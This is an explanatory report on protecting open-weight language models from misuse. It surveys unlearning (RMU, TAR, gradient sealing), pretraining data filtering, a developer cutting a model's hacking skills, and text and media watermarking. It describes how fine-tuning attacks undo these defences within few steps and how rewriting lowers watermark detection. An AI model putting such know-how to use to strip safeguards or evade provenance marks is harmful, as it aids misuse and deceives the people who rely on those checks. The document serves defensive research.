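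The number of fine-tuning steps a defence withstands can make it sound stronger than it is. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data might be harder than paying for the computing, but according to the survey, it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. The survey identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

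### Unlearning by scrambling the model's activity

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or abilities. To test it, researchers need a way to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing a guide to making weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test and an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

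*The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), as published, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapons builder would need, such as an early step towards it or one component of it. Specialists wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Each question has four choices, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%.

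RMU works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that linear probes also read. It fine-tunes the model with two aims. On hazardous text, the activations at one chosen layer should move towards a random point that has nothing to do with the text. On ordinary text, they should stay where they were. The training minimises a total loss, which is a number that measures how far the model is from meeting these aims:

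Forget loss = average of ‖*a*′(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖² over tokens *t* in hazardous text

Retain loss = average of ‖*a*′(*t*) − *a*(*t*)‖² over tokens *t* in ordinary text

Total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

*a*(*t*) is the original model's list of activations for token *t*, and *a*′(*t*) is the new model's. The double bars with a square denote squared distance. *u* is a random direction of length 1 that stays the same throughout training, *c* sets how far along *u* the target lies, and *α* sets how much weight preserving ordinary performance gets.

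Suppose each list has only two numbers. If *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, the target is (6, 8). A sentence about a dangerous virus that originally produced (3, 1) has a forget loss of 3² + 7² = 58. If training moves its activations to (5, 7), the loss falls to 1² + 1² = 2. If the activations for a sentence about gardening drift from (2, 4) to (4, 4), they add a retain loss of 4, which training can reduce by moving them back toward (2, 4).

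*Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which describes RMU as still one of the most widely used unlearning methods, explains why this stops the model from answering. If all hazardous text produces the same activations at the chosen layer, the later layers receive the same input for every hazardous question and so produce the same output.

The first results looked very good. RMU reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. On the larger Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, and the academic knowledge score from 72.6% to 70.6%. Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Scores on these questions were similar to scores on the public ones before and after unlearning, which suggests that RMU affected more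 than the topics in the public test.

### Had the knowledge gone?

The Center for AI Safety said on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". A low WMDP score can't establish this, because a model may stop picking the right answers when it still has the knowledge but something prevents it from using it.

Li and colleagues ran two other checks. They trained linear probes to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak on two questions. It quickly extracted the answers from the original model, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after more than seven hours. Both results are consistent with the knowledge having been either removed or thoroughly scrambled. The researchers wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates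 knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three of the model's layers.

Fine-tuning is a better test, as long as the training examples don't contain the missing knowledge. Concordia AI and Z.AI report that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by training models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples can't teach a model virology, so if it can answer virology questions again afterward, most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

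One post on the subject is titled *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a more specific explanation. A model's activations vary a lot in a few main directions and only slightly in many others. RMU makes most of its changes along the main directions, where later training can easily reverse them. The paper therefore proposes a version that makes its changes along the minor directions.

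Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for hosted models. A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before it puts the model into service. They said they had not solved the problem of people retraining an open-weight model.

### Practising against the attacker

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) was an early attempt to solve that problem. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reasoned that a developer should train a model for how it will behave after an attack, since this is what matters once the weights are public. Their method first applies an ordinary form of unlearning and then repeats a loop:

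1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how much dangerous ability the copy has regained.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would restore less ability, while keeping its performance on ordinary text.
4. Discard the copy and start again with another simulated attack.

The researchers ran this loop 750 times. In symbols, it looks for weights *θ* that minimise

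*λ*₁ × average of *L*(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × *R*(*θ*)

where attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, *L* is high if the attacked copy has regained the dangerous ability, and *R* is high if the original has become worse at ordinary text. The two *λ*s set the balance between the aims. For biology, the researchers gave the first aim four times the weight of the second.

Doing step 3 exactly would take a great deal of computing, because it requires working out how a small change to the original would affect the copy 64 steps later. As a shortcut, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It can then work out which adjustment would make the attacked copy worse at the dangerous task and apply that same adjustment to the original.

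The choice of *L* also mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model if the attacked copy predicted dangerous text badly, the model learned to do very badly in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, so that the copy spreads its predictions over many possible next words, worked better and eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

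They then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. The table below shows their results for Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject and defence | General knowledge | WMDP score before attack | Average WMDP score after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
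| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, no defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU lost most of its effect after the attacks, while TAR kept most of its effect. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 percentage points in the biology test, about 30% of the model's lead over guessing. Few developers would accept such a loss if competitors could release an undamaged model.

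The averages may also overstate TAR's robustness, because an attacker needs only one method that works. An average of 35.2% could mean that every attack restored a little biology knowledge, or that about four of the 26 restored all of it and the rest restored none. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning it had not been trained against, but they expected that later work could easily fix this.

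TAR did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on a TAR-trained model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary one.

### Where these defences stand in 2026

Later tests have not supported the hope that TAR's weaknesses would be easy to fix. One of the five hardened models that Hossain and colleagues broke had been trained with TAR, although their test measured refusals and not knowledge. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) retested TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire on the attacker, and found both susceptible to simple attacks.

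*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that attackers have consistently undone the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most, and defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

The survey contrasts this with inventors' own tests, in which they often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of the contrast comes from using different units, since several hundred steps at 16 examples each is several thousand examples. Even so, it seems wise to put less trust in a defence that only its inventors have attacked, because they may stop looking for weaknesses once they can no longer break it.

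These results also affect a technical researcher's choice between working on misuse and misalignment. A year spent on this unsolved problem is worth little if the resulting defence fails within minutes. The problem is also not entirely neglected. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences in the past several years, but have made only modest progress. The work needs machine learning skill, as people who object to leaving misuse to other institutions argue. It doesn't usually need a job at an AI company, because anyone can download an open-weight model and experiment on it. Most of TAR's inventors worked at universities and non-profits. But only the developer can apply a defence before the weights become public.

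### Blocking the path back

A more recent approach tries to interfere with learning itself. Fine-tuning relies on gradients, which are calculations of how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors. If the gradient for a weight is close to zero, training will hardly change it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, argue that earlier methods suppress dangerous answers but leave these gradients large, so an attacker can soon train the ability back in. (This is a different group from the one that developed RMU.)

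The method relies on small units inside many language models. Each model has millions of them, and each unit passes the number it receives through a fixed curve that is almost flat for very negative numbers. A unit on the flat part barely responds to small changes in its input, so little of the gradient gets through it.

The researchers first fine-tune a disposable copy on a sample of dangerous text and note which units' inputs rise most, since these are probably the units that an attack would use. They then go back to the original model and train it to keep those units' inputs very negative on dangerous text. The same training also suppresses dangerous answers and preserves ordinary performance:

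Total loss = suppression loss + *λ*ₛ × sealing loss + *λ*ᵣ × retain loss

The sealing loss is zero when a unit's input is below a chosen negative threshold, and it grows with the square of the input's distance above that threshold.

To test the method on Zephyr-7B, the researchers split their dangerous documents between the defender and the attacker. They adjusted all the defences so that each model kept at least 95% of its original general performance. The attack then ran for 150 steps of 16 examples each.

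| Defence | Biology score after 125 attack steps | Highest biology score with at least 90% of general performance intact | Cybersecurity score after 125 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.0% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 34.2% | 32.5% |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1% | 35.0% | 30.2% |

Gradient sealing did much better than no defence, but barely better than RMU. In biology, it did slightly better than RMU on one of these measures and slightly worse on the other.

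Surprisingly, the biology score of the model with RMU stayed below 35% here, whereas attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues' test raised the score of a model with RMU to 64.9% on average. The two groups used different models, but the more likely explanation is that this attack was too mild to distinguish a durable defence from a fragile one. The table therefore provides little evidence of how gradient sealing would do against a determined attacker.

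A second experiment tested whether sealing could stop an attacker from teaching models made-up facts about 20 fictional authors, which the models had never learned. Sealing helped somewhat on small models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, the attacker scored 90.9 out of 100 without a defence and 92.9 with sealing. Sealing roughly halved the attacker's score on that model when the defender had trained on exactly the facts the attacker would later use, but a real defender can't expect to know those facts in advance.

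The results may have been weak partly because most of the gradient could still get through the sealed units. In a smaller model, sealing made the chosen units only about 23% less responsive to the attacker's text. It also made them 11% less responsive to ordinary text.

Some researchers have tried teaching models falsehoods instead of removing their dangerous knowledge. For example, a model might learn a wrong procedure for making a weapon and then confidently mislead anyone who asked how to make one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes this as a possible complement to unlearning, but reports that the false beliefs don't yet carry over reliably to new situations and can have unwanted effects on related knowledge.

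### Useful knowledge that is also dangerous

Even if unlearning were permanent, developers would still have to decide what the model should forget. RMU removed introductory knowledge of virology and computer security along with the hazardous material, although it kept most knowledge of biology and computer science. Li and colleagues did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

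The researchers had also collected harmless biology texts to help RMU preserve related knowledge, but RMU did better with general Wikipedia articles, because training on closely related texts tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. Developers therefore face a trade-off, since the texts that would best protect useful biology knowledge may also bring back the dangerous knowledge.

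The damage can extend to safe questions. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forgotten subject could make models treated with methods like RMU misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. This makes sense if the model has learned to scramble its activity whenever such words appear. A doctor who mentions a virus in passing might then get a nonsensical answer.

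Better methods may reduce this collateral damage, but they can't eliminate the overlap. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that unlearning can't be adjusted for who is asking or why. It removes an answer for vaccine researchers and weapons builders alike.

Wybitul instead proposes a form of trusted access, which requires a hosted model. A developer could combine this with unlearning by publishing the weights of an unlearned model and offering the full model only to approved users on its own servers. Legitimate virologists would then keep access to the knowledge, though with less of the privacy and freedom that make open weights attractive.

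### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model can also use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt, as people do when they ask a chatbot to explain a document. Many models can now search the web too. Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude that even successful unlearning seems insufficient for models that are good at learning from their prompts.

Experiments summarised in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* support this concern. After researchers filtered dangerous biology out of a model's pretraining data, the model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answers. Some defences added after training stopped the model from using such texts, but fine-tuning could undo them. A classifier might detect the dangerous text in the prompt, but developers can rely on one only if the model is hosted.

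Forgetting could still have some value. Human experts are better than novices at finding information in their field because they know what to search for and which results to trust. The survey suggests the same may be true of models, though it reports no known direct test of this in large models. If so, a model without the knowledge would be less help to a novice who can't tell which papers matter. Removing the knowledge would hinder a trained virologist much less, because they could give the model the right papers.

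## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data work better?

Unlearning tries to take out knowledge a model already has, while pretraining data filtering removes hazardous material before the main training run so that the model never learns from it. Filtering matters most for open-weight models. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, their developers can do little to prevent misuse after release, so they have to do more during pretraining.

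### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Modern training sets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read or for a large model to check cheaply. The researchers therefore designed a filter that spends very little effort on most of them:

1. A language model extracts key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents about potentially dangerous biology.
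2. A simple text search looks for these terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data.
3. A classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to be hazardous. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 documents, including hazardous and harmless biology that experts had labelled.
4. The filter removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold.

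The text search alone might remove a leaflet that tells hospital patients how to avoid infections, but the classifier can keep it in the training data. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, and the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The developer then trains a model on what remains and tests it for hazardous and ordinary knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (also called weights) on 550 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion included extra specialised material.

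To be cautious, they skipped the classifier for the general text and removed every document the word search had flagged, 8.42% of the total. For the specialised material, they used the classifier for one model but not another. Their results therefore come mostly from a crude word search, and using the classifier more widely might have kept more harmless science in the training data.

### What the filtered models knew

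The researchers first had to fix the WMDP biology questions, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the four together.

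On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, but by less than circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models with circuit breaking, and for far more steps than outside testers had confirmed for earlier defences. The attack was still inexpensive to attempt. It took 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, not counting the work of collecting the text.

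Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This suggests that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, and that the filtered models had never learned it.

The filtered models could still use hazardous facts supplied in a prompt, but this weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a form of trusted access in which the developer keeps dual-use papers in a separate database and lets the model consult it only when working for approved users.

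### Why a missing fact can be quick to learn

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no hazardous knowledge won't necessarily be slow to acquire it.

One reason is that harmless training can teach most of what a new task requires. In one experiment, a small language model took about 75 training steps to learn a new task, sorting two kinds of news story. A model with random weights had not learned it after 1,000 steps. Similarly, a model that knows ordinary biology may need to learn only a little virology to become dangerous.

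The other reason is that learning speed depends on a model's weights, which can differ between models that behave identically. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, and gives the right answer when *a* × *b* = 1. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the model always outputs 0 and so contains no trace of the right answer. The same is true if both weights are 0.

Fine-tuning changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. The two models start out equally wrong. In the first, increasing *a* increases the product, so a single step of the right size makes *a* equal to 1 and the answer correct. In the second, changing either weight alone leaves the product at 0, so fine-tuning never changes either one.

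Large language models also contain pairs of weight sets that affect the model's answers only through their product. Without any training or data, anyone can multiply the first set by 8 and divide the second by 8, which leaves the answers unchanged. But the simplest kind of fine-tuning then trains the second set 64 times as fast as before and the first set 64 times as slowly.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each version of O'Brien and colleagues' models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with four questions per step, and held back 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the first column of figures, which gives medians.

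| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score on training questions | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had trained on all the hazardous documents. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, or that relearning would be just as slow for a cleverer attacker.

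At one point Rosati and colleagues call the original tamper resistance simply an artifact of how the weights were arranged, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Their attack lasted 293 steps instead of 10,000 and used short questions instead of scientific papers. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one on new questions, though with 100 questions and three runs that gap could be chance. Elsewhere they limit the finding to "these runs and budget" and accept that filtering can be useful even if it can't guarantee slow relearning.

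The original findings that don't depend on learning speed still hold. Before any fine-tuning, the filtered models scored at chance on the harder version of the test. Training them on unrelated text did not restore the hazardous knowledge, although it often restores knowledge removed by unlearning. An attacker therefore has to find hazardous material and supply it, which is harder for a novice than for an expert.

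### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents also removes any harmless text in them. If a long history of a port city has one paragraph on treating cholera, a medical filter of this kind has to discard the whole history or keep that paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead.

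Their models were too small to show much real weapons ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to keep the models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens, but training skipped them when adjusting the weights. In the other, they replaced the medical tokens with a blank placeholder, which hides the information completely but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

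The classifier has to judge each token in context, because "virus" can mean an infection or malicious software. Labelling millions of tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a tool from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models. The tool breaks a model's activations down into recognisable features, such as one for references to health and medicine. They labelled tokens as medical if they strongly activated several medical features, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels.

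Across a range of filter strengths, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

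The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model knew before anyone tampered with it, not how much harder an attack would be. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the model trained with placeholders needed about 13 times as much text to catch up with the unfiltered model as the one treated with RMU did. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, a far smaller advantage over unlearning than O'Brien and colleagues had found.

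The experiments suggest that a model can learn to recognise and refuse questions about a dangerous subject without understanding it, at least with token filtering. After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because the model only has to tell unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

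### Training against the removed material

The documents that a filter removes can also serve as examples of what the model should not learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models on filtered text but interrupted the training every 50 steps to make them worse at predicting medical documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

Ordinary step: new weights = old weights − *η* × gradient of the loss on ordinary text

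Suppression step: new weights = old weights + *cη* × gradient of the loss on medical text

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The ordinary step changes the weights to reduce the loss, while the suppression step changes them to increase it. *η* sets the size of an ordinary step, and *c* sets how much stronger the suppression is. In the main experiments, *c* was 3 or 5.

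Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and took the suppression examples from the most medical quarter of what they removed. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted other medical papers as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took for each model size, measured in parameters.

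| Defence | 113 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, the necessary fine-tuning was about 20 times greater with suppression than with document filtering alone. Suppression did little harm to other abilities. General text prediction hardly changed, and the model lost somewhat more biology knowledge than with document filtering but less than with token filtering or RMU.

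The advantage over document filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. That trend is more encouraging than any single figure, and most defences against tampering have no similar trend in their favour. But leading models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than these, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each combination of size and method. They also haven't shown that suppression works on hazardous subjects.

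In absolute terms, the protection is still weak. The 2.09 million tokens amount to about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, which used a model nearly seven times as large, two chips would process them in about seven minutes. Every method Glarou and Jaggi tried failed within their fine-tuning limit. They chose the training speed that worked best for the attacker against each model, which partly meets Rosati and colleagues' criticism, but they acknowledge that they didn't try every way of modifying the weights.

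Document filtering failed here after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million, but the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas the WMDP questions require particular facts. The unfiltered model was also easier to match in the newer test, because it had trained on about 20 billion tokens instead of 550 billion. Neither the 100,000 nor the 300 million figure is therefore a good estimate of how long a filter would delay someone who wanted help with a weapon.

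### Hacking as a kind of programming

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Hacking falls in between, because it requires both some specialised facts and a general skill with code that developers want their models to have.

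The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the model's reward-based training. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

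Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. Within three attempts, a version trained with the security material exploited 90.5% of the flaws, the released version exploited 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 exploited 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Further training without any cuts would therefore have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts prevented only about a sixth of that gain, 9.5 points. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but a hacker whose tool fails on one flaw can usually try another.

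Moonshot said it didn't want the release to extend what freely available models could do, a more modest aim than preventing misuse. By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, below the uncut version and above the released one. Maier notes that Moonshot also defends open access because it helps people find and fix flaws in old software.

It is less clear why the cuts achieved so little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept most of what K3 had learned about security in pretraining. This makes it a poor test of filtering data from the start of training. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material.

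But even a perfect filter might not have made much difference. Finding an exploitable flaw takes much the same skill as debugging, because both involve following data through a program and noticing inputs its author didn't expect. A filter that removed everything that teaches this skill would also make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Weapons-related virology is easier to give up, since few customers need it.

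*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case. Beam's developers excluded malware, exploit collections and accounts of how attackers operate from its training data, and also trained the model to refuse. They judge that it can still help with attacks that follow known patterns but can't carry out a difficult intrusion by itself, which puts it about level with comparable open-weight models. Unlike Moonshot, they give no score for a version trained on the excluded material, so the effect of excluding it is unknown.

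Outsiders can't easily make that comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of K3 by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The two institutes could test K3.1 Pro's published weights in the same way, but they would need Moonshot's help to test the uncut version. To find out how much hacking ability comes from ordinary code, someone would have to pretrain a leading model twice, with and without the security material. Each run could account for a large part of the cost of developing such a model.

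## Can AI-made content be marked so that others can recognise it?

Refusals, classifiers, unlearning and data filtering limit what a misuser can get from a model. Other safeguards can help after someone has generated a fake photograph, a cloned voice or a thousand bogus reviews. They provide evidence of where the content came from (its provenance), including whether an AI system made it.

There are three ways to recognise AI-made content, and they depend on different people. A developer can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, while its model writes or draws. A camera or a program can attach signed metadata to a finished file. This metadata records the file's origin, and nobody can change it without breaking the signature. If content has neither, a detector can still guess its origin from the content itself.

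| Method | Who must act | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The developer inserts it, and someone with the key checks for it | Heavy rewriting, or a model without a watermark |
| Signed metadata | The maker of the camera or software signs the file, and later programs and platforms keep the note | Screenshots, format changes and many uploads |
| Detector | Anyone with machine learning skill can train one | People who write like a model, and models that write like people |

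Detectors need the least cooperation from AI developers, since other companies can build them independently. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that detection companies such as Pangram look for habits of phrasing, such as overusing the word "quietly". But these habits can change with each new model, and some people have them too. OpenAI shelved its own text detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age.

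### A watermark made of word choices

Text has no pixels in which to hide a pattern, so a text watermark has to use the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed an early method that is easy to follow. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The watermark adds three steps before each pick:

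1. A program combines a secret key with the previous token to produce a number that looks random.
2. This number splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" list, with a share *γ* of the tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The program raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, *δ*.

In the researchers' main example, *δ* was 2, which multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by e², or about 7.4. This makes little difference when the next token is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", but when many tokens would do equally well, the model will usually pick a green one.

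The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the green list for each position, counts the green tokens *g* among all *T* tokens, and computes

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

Someone writing without the key would use about *γT* green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count, so *z* measures how many standard deviations the observed count is above *γT*.

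Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green for each token, and 130 of the tokens are green. Then *z* = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. Longer texts are easier to identify. With the same 65% share of green tokens, an 800-token passage would score about 8.5.

Now suppose someone replaces half of the 200 tokens without knowing the key. The remaining 100 include about 65 green ones, and the new 100 include about 50 by chance, so *g* falls to 115 and *z* to about 2.1. Roughly one unmarked passage in 60 would score that high. This assumes that the untouched tokens keep their green lists, which is nearly true if the person rewrites one continuous half. Each list depends on the token before it, so scattered changes would alter more of the lists and lower *z* to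 about 1.1.

In a test with a small language model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages. Most of the passages they missed had left the model few choices of words, typically because it was reciting memorised text.

### How SynthID differs

The green list makes some words more likely, which could make the writing worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, has a mode that avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude and traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

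SynthID-Text chooses each word through a tournament between possible next words. Suppose a model would write "grey" 60% of the time and "overcast" 40% of the time. In a simplified tournament, two candidates are drawn using those probabilities. Both are "grey" 36% of the time and both are "overcast" 16% of the time. In the other 48% of cases they differ, and the word with the higher score wins. The scores are computed from the key and the preceding words. Over many sentences each word scores higher equally often, so "grey" wins 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, the same as without the tournament. Someone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether the words in a text score higher than expected by chance.

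The same example shows why some text can barely carry a watermark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both candidates will almost always be "Mathematica", so the key rarely affects which word is chosen. Computer code has the same problem wherever it has to be exact.

Google tested the effect on quality by watermarking some of its Gemini chatbot's responses. The test covered nearly 20 million responses, according to Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?* Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked answers, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These ratings are a crude measure, so the test could have missed a subtle effect, but a large loss of quality is very unlikely. SynthID-Text also has a mode that does alter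 the odds, which makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly lowers quality.

### Signed metadata

Google also uses SynthID to hide patterns in images, audio and video. In these formats, developers increasingly combine it with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity's (C2PA) open standard for signed metadata. A program that follows the standard records how it made or edited a file, computes a short fingerprint of the contents, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

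C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. Some camera manufacturers also use its standard, so it can provide evidence that a photograph is genuine or that an image is AI-made.

The signature protects the note from tampering but can't stop anyone from removing it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing, format changes and ordinary uploads among the things that can destroy the note. OpenAI therefore added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. A watermark holds less information than signed metadata but is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both, and if it finds neither, it gives no verdict on where the content came from.

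### What European law now requires

Until recently, marking was mostly voluntary. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December. Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

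Organisations that publish AI-made content have a separate duty to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

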